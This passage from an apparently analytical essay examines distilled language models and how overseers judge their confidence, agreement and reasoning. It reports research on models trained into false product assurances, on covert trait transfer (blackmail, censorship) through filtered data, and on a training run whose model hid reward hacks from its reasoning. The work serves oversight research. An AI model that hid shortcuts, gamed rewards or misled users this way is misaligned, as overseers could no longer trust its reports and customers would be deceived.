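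Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models as shopping assistants, before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying the customer. When an assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it said that the product had it 21% of the time before this training and 85% afterwards. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 12% to 68%. Their index of indifference to truth rose by 0.285. They conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, not much more confused about it. The training was reinforcement learning, not distillation, but a student that copied such an assistant's text would learn from its false assurances.

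The index measures indifference but not exaggeration. Suppose we adapted it to stated percentages. A student that always added 30 points to its internal confidence would get a perfect score of 0, because its words would rise and fall with that confidence. One answer with 60% internal and 90% stated confidence can't tell us which fault the student has. We would also have to look at answers where its internal confidence is 30%. If it says 60% there, it exaggerates, and a developer can correct it by subtracting 30. If it still says 90%, it is indifferent, and there is nothing in its words to correct. (Some of R1's students have a different mismatch, with cautious wording but no lower internal confidence.)

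### How people respond to a model's certainty

How much "90% sure" misleads people depends on how they respond to it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong, and most came with a sign of high or low confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so the effect of the confidence label was small but about as large as the effect of correctness.

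*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in people's confidence in their own decisions, which averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI system was very certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. Whether the system's advice was correct affected their confidence less.

After the ratings, Warren and colleagues told people whether the answer had been right. Trust fell more among those who had seen a high-confidence label, and the researchers conclude that confident mistakes damage trust the most. Part of the larger fall may be because these people's trust had started higher.

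People also disagree about what confidence means. In Warren and colleagues' eight interviews, some participants took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that a very confident system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to, and even a perfectly calibrated figure could mislead her about whether that check had happened.

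In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people whether they would rely on a model's answer to a hard geography question or look it up. They relied on answers that began with strong wording 65% of the time. In a separate test on general knowledge, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 49% of those from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If half of our student's confident answers were wrong and people relied on them at the same 65% rate, people would rely on a wrong answer in about a third of cases (0.65 × 0.5).

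People relied even more on plain answers than on strongly worded ones, so removing the confidence phrase wouldn't solve the problem. A student that answers only "Cleisthenes" may mislead its user more than one that adds "90% sure".

Hedging doesn't always help either. Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. Hedges can help people choose which answers to accept only if they appear mainly on wrong answers, so a model must distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones as well as express doubt.

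### What an honest student could say

Anderson suggests that a real speaker in Matilda's position would probably begin with something like "I have been told that". A student could say "The model I learned from would be 90% sure it was Cleisthenes". But Matilda remembers her conversation with Nancy, while training doesn't store a source beside each fact. The student would need some way to tell whether it learned the name from R1's text or from a history page years earlier in its development. Even if its statement were true, it could mislead a user who assumed that the student was as reliable as its teacher.

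A more useful answer would be, "It was probably Cleisthenes. I get about half of questions like this right, and I can't tell you what the evidence is."

A student can learn how reliable it is from its developer's tests, just as Matilda can learn from the hospital how reliable Nancy is. It can therefore report its record without inspecting its own internal state. It does have to recognise which part of the record applies to the question, and to say when nobody has tested it on questions of that kind.

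Being honest about its evidence is harder for the student, because it can probably write several plausible reasons for its answer and would have to know whether any of them led to it. Copying its teacher's admissions won't teach it this, just as copying doesn't teach a student when to say "I don't know". A developer could instead alter the student's reasoning steps, see which answers change, and train it to admit that its stated reasons didn't lead to its answer when the answer stays the same. This would be a rough guide, since an answer can also depend on a step for bad reasons.

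## What can an overseer conclude from a student's confidence or agreement?

An overseer is anyone who must decide how far to trust a model's work, such as a hospital that uses a medical model or a developer about to release one. The overseer of a student model often has the teacher's test results, the teacher's answers to compare with the student's, and the student's own confidence and reasoning. This evidence is much less informative than it looks unless someone has also tested the student on questions with known answers.

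### Relying on tests of the teacher

Suppose a hospital has tested R1 thoroughly and wants to switch to one of its students, which costs less to run. The hospital couldn't conclude much about the student's calibration from R1's results, since Zeng and colleagues found higher calibration errors in R1's students on all six of their tests. Even a teacher's abilities may not carry over. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that Qwen models became less capable after training on ordinary chat responses from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

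Distillation can also weaken good behaviour. Max Zhang, Derek Liu and colleagues trained three small models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, hoping to make them refuse harmful requests in more languages, but the training made the students less safe (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*).

A student can pick up traits that its developer never meant to teach. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every response that contained anything except numbers and separators, then trained a student on the rest. The student came to prefer owls. The researchers also passed on misaligned behaviour through data that looked just as harmless. But the effect was reliable only when the teacher and student started from the same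 base model, or closely related ones.

A short calculation suggests why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the student has the base model's weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change Δ, which includes the love of owls. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference then moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

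$$\langle \Delta,\; \eta J^{\top} J \Delta \rangle = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

If a student and teacher start from the same weights, learning to match the teacher on numbers also moves the student some way towards the teacher in general. This holds whatever inputs the training uses, but the calculation behind it fails if the models started from different weights. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a student learns to classify digits from a teacher's outputs on pure noise, provided that the two share their initial weights.

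Moving towards the teacher doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiment with open models. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its responses about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 21% of responses with a rank of 8, 50% with a rank of 32 and 22% with a rank of 256. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead.

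How often the student mentioned wolves also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The student mentioned them 50% of the time when tested with the same prompt used in training, and 13% of the time when tested without it. An overseer who tests with only one prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears with another.

### Traits that survive filtering

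Traits can also pass between models that don't share initial weights, when the student learns from ordinary responses instead of numbers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes training the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on responses to 10,000 prompts, with a different teacher each time. When the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student picked up its habit of doubting that the year was 2026, and also a tendency to commit blackmail in a contrived test. The student picked up neither trait when the responses to the same prompts came from the open models QwQ-32B and R1. A third trait, expressing distress when a user keeps saying an answer is wrong, hardly depended on the teacher.

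An overseer can't conclude that a student lacks a trait just because its training data contains no examples of that trait. When the researchers deleted the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, the student's confusion about the year barely changed. Replacing those responses with another teacher's removed the confusion. The results were the same for blackmail, using 540 prompts that involved role-play. Apparently, the remaining responses still carry enough of the teacher's manner for the student to pick up the trait, whereas the replacements give it something else to learn.

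Arthur Conmy found a similar pattern with political censorship in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026). The teacher was a Qwen model that denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on topics such as Tiananmen Square. The student was a small Llama base model trained on about 20,000 of the teacher's responses to general prompts. A filter found only four that touched on sensitive Chinese topics, and Conmy removed them.

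| What the Llama student learned from | Share of documented facts it denied |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original base model) | about 1% |
| Qwen's filtered responses | about 35% |
| The same, plus 660 questions about China answered by Qwen | 48% |
| The same, plus 660 questions about China answered by a more honest model | about 5% |

The cause is still unclear. Later work suggests it may be responses about politics in general, in which case the filter was too narrow. Other traits transferred less easily. When the teacher was a Gemma model that committed blackmail in nearly every test, one student's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%, but another's didn't rise at all.

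In July 2026, the company CTGT got the opposite result on censorship, which its founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B about finance, then asked both models 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a sensitive Chinese subject with a comparable one from elsewhere. For example, one pair matched the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers, and their scores agreed closely with a sample of human scores. The teacher scored 45 points lower on the core political questions about China than on their counterparts.

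Gorlla reports that every student stayed within one point of its original model. Figures in *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a guide by the security company Penligent, show a 1.8-point difference for the student taught by DeepSeek, but in the opposite direction from its teacher. In both accounts, the censorship didn't measurably transfer.

The study tested one pair of models with very narrow training, so Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* goes too far in reporting that the finding undercuts one of the US government's main worries about Chinese models. DeepSeek supplied short hints where the student had made a mistake, and the student then trained on about 100 tokens of its own corrected reasoning, so it saw very little of DeepSeek's writing. Conmy's student saw thousands of whole responses and started as a base model, with less settled behaviour of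 its own. The absence of Chinese topics doesn't explain the difference, because Conmy's training data had almost none either.

An overseer who knows that a teacher has a fault should test the student for it. But testing only for the teacher's faults isn't enough, because the student may also have faults that its teacher lacks, such as the medical errors that Jiang and colleagues found in their student's reasoning.

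### When is agreement a second opinion?

The hospital might instead keep both models and trust an answer more when they agree. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks when a novice should become more confident because more experts agree with the first. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but once we know what he believes, we learn nothing more from their agreement.

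Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem. Let H be a claim, X the first expert's belief in it and Y the second expert's. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid X, Y)}{P(\neg H \mid X, Y)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \cdot \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \cdot \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The last fraction is the evidence that the second expert's agreement adds. It compares how likely she is to agree with the first expert when he is right with how likely she is to agree when he is wrong. If she follows him blindly, she agrees either way, so the fraction is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence.

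Suppose both answers to a yes/no question are equally likely at first, and two sources are each right 80% of the time. The odds on the first source's answer are 4 to 1. If the second source is independent, it agrees 80% of the time when the first is right and 20% of the time when the first is wrong, so its agreement raises the odds to 16 to 1. If it instead copies the first source half the time and otherwise answers independently, it agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, so its agreement raises the odds only to 6 to 1.

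| How often the second source copies the first | How often they agree | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 94% |
| Half the time | 84% | 86% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

Here, the sources that agree most often add the least evidence, so high agreement between a student and its teacher can be falsely reassuring. A disagreement can be more useful. In the first two rows, it lowers the chance that the first source is right to 50%, so the overseer knows to look further. The overseer never gets this warning from the source that always copies.

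A student can be useless as a second opinion even if it doesn't always copy its teacher. Suppose the teacher is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and the student gives the teacher's answer 90% of the time, whether or not that answer is right. The student is then right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). But the teacher is right 80% of the time whether the student agrees or disagrees, so the student's agreement gives an overseer no evidence that the teacher is right. Goldman calls a source like this a "non-discriminating reflector".

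The philosopher Zach Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by asking what we should have expected beforehand. If we could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one of their beliefs alone. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. One can imagine exceptions, such as a follower who chose her guru after carefully comparing several. If we don't know how good the guru is, her allegiance is some evidence in his favour. But a student model doesn't choose its teacher. The developer's choice may be evidence, but it doesn't become stronger evidence each time the models agree on another answer.

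Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. She can reach her conclusion independently, like a second eyewitness, or she can examine the first expert's reasons and be ready to reject them. A student model may do a little of both. It learned some history from pretraining before it saw R1's text, and it may notice a mistake if the overseer shows it R1's argument. However, the distillation loss rewards the student as much for matching R1's mistakes as for matching R1's correct answers.

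In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, the students that learned only their teachers' top choices were well calibrated only when predicting what their teachers would choose. When a student like that is 95% sure of an answer, the overseer learns mainly that the teacher would probably give the same answer.

To measure how much a student's agreement is worth, an overseer can give both models a few hundred questions with known answers and compare the teacher's accuracy where they agree to its accuracy where they disagree. If the two figures are about the same, the student's agreement isn't evidence that the teacher is right. The questions should resemble those users ask, because the student may have useful knowledge of its own in one subject and only its teacher's in another.

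### Models that share errors without sharing a teacher

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, either because they learned from similar text or because some questions are hard for both. Suppose that two unrelated models are each right 99% of the time on easy questions and 61% of the time on hard ones, and that half the questions are hard. Each is right 80% of the time overall, as in the earlier example. Even if their errors are independent within each group, a shared answer is right 90% of the time instead of 94%. On the hard questions, where a second opinion matters most, a shared answer is right only 71% of the time.

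In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They found that mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable, and that a model acting as a judge tends to give higher marks to models similar to itself. One judge, Gemma 2 27B, assessed models from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families as well as its own.

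A student is trained to resemble its teacher, so having either grade the other's work seems especially risky. An unrelated model is a better judge, but people should check some of its grades, as two clinicians did for Jiang and colleagues.

The overseer may not know which models are related, since two products with different names may share a teacher. Asking the models who made them isn't a reliable check. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, the open model OLMo-3-32B gave no consistent answer when asked who it worked for. It named OpenAI in seven of eight samples after training on GPT-4o's responses, and Anthropic in seven of eight after training on Claude Sonnet 4's. But training on responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5 had little effect. If a model names another company, the overseer has a reason to investigate, but a model may have learned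 from another company's model without naming that company.

### Handing over the doubtful cases

Many overseers can't check every answer, so they let a student that is cheap to run handle most questions and pass the ones it is unsure about to a person or a stronger model. This works only if the student is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, which discrimination measures.

Suppose a student answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and an overseer has time to check 20 of the answers. If the student gives 95% confidence every time, she can only choose at random, and she will find about four of the 20 mistakes. If it gives 40% confidence to 20 answers, of which 12 are wrong, and 90% to the rest, she can check the 20 low-confidence answers and find 12 mistakes.

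The overseer might instead set a confidence threshold of 85% and hand over every answer below it. The table compares the two policies for four students that give the same 100 answers.

| Student's confidence | Right after a check of the 20 least confident answers | Answers below 85% | Right after a check of all answers below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all | 84 | 0 | 80 |
| 80% on all | 84 | 100 | 100 |
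| 90% on 80 answers, 40% on 20 | 92 | 20 | 92 |
| 99% on 80 answers, 95% on 20 | 92 | 0 | 80 |

The student that always gives 80% is perfectly calibrated, but the checker must either choose among its answers at random or check them all. The student that gives 99% and 95% is badly overconfident but ranks its answers well, so an overseer can use its confidence by checking the least confident answers, but not by relying on the threshold. A developer with some marked answers could fix this by moving the threshold to 97%, but no threshold helps with a student that gives the same figure every time.

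Some distilled models come close to this worst case. After self-distillation, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen student gave nearly every answer about tools almost 100% confidence, though about a third of its answers were wrong. An overseer who reviewed only answers below 85% confidence would have seen very few of those mistakes, and might have taken the short list of doubtful cases as a sign that the student was doing well. Training a student's confidence on its own record can help, but Xi and colleagues' student was still fairly confident of the mistakes it made consistently, so an overseer who sees only the doubtful cases will tend to miss those mistakes.

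The choice of reviewer for the doubtful cases also matters. If the hospital passes the 20 least confident answers to the student's own teacher, the teacher may repeat some mistakes the student learned from it. Suppose the teacher repeats six of the 12 wrong answers and gets the other 14 cases right. The total then rises to 86 right instead of 92, and the two models agree on six wrong answers. For these cases, a person or an unrelated model may be a better choice, even if the teacher is more accurate on average.

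The overseer should also occasionally check a random sample of the confident answers. Otherwise nobody will notice if users start asking different kinds of questions and the student answers them confidently but wrongly.

### Reading the reasoning

The student's reasoning traces could reveal a problem that its answers and confidence don't show, such as a shortcut in a piece of code. But they can do so only if they continue to reflect what the student does. An accident at Google shows how training can weaken that connection, although it involved reinforcement learning, not distillation.

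The accident involved a penalty Google used to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut that doesn't do the task as intended. In one small training run, Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

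During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. An overseer who searched for those words would have thought the model was improving. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by about 26%, unmentioned hacks became roughly four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ≈ 46, up from 11.2).

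The comparison run makes it more likely that the penalty was responsible. When the reasoning was excluded from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed about as frequent throughout training. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why.

Distillation on reasoning traces also shapes what a model writes, but by training it to imitate the teacher's text rather than to avoid particular admissions. If the teacher's traces rarely mention its shortcuts, the student may learn the shortcuts without learning to mention them. A developer who deletes every trace that mentions a shortcut could make this worse, because the unmentioned shortcuts would stay in the data. None of these studies tests this directly, but it seems a real risk, because Google DeepMind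 achieved little by deleting examples of a trait, and students' written steps often don't match how they reach their answers.

An overseer should still read the reasoning, because a trace that describes a shortcut is a good reason to examine the solution. The overseer learns much less from a trace that mentions no shortcut, particularly if the developer trained the student on traces selected for looking honest. The safer check is to look for shortcuts in the student's finished work, before and after distillation, and count how many its reasoning mentions. If mentions become rarer but shortcuts do not, the traces have become less useful for oversight, even if they read better.
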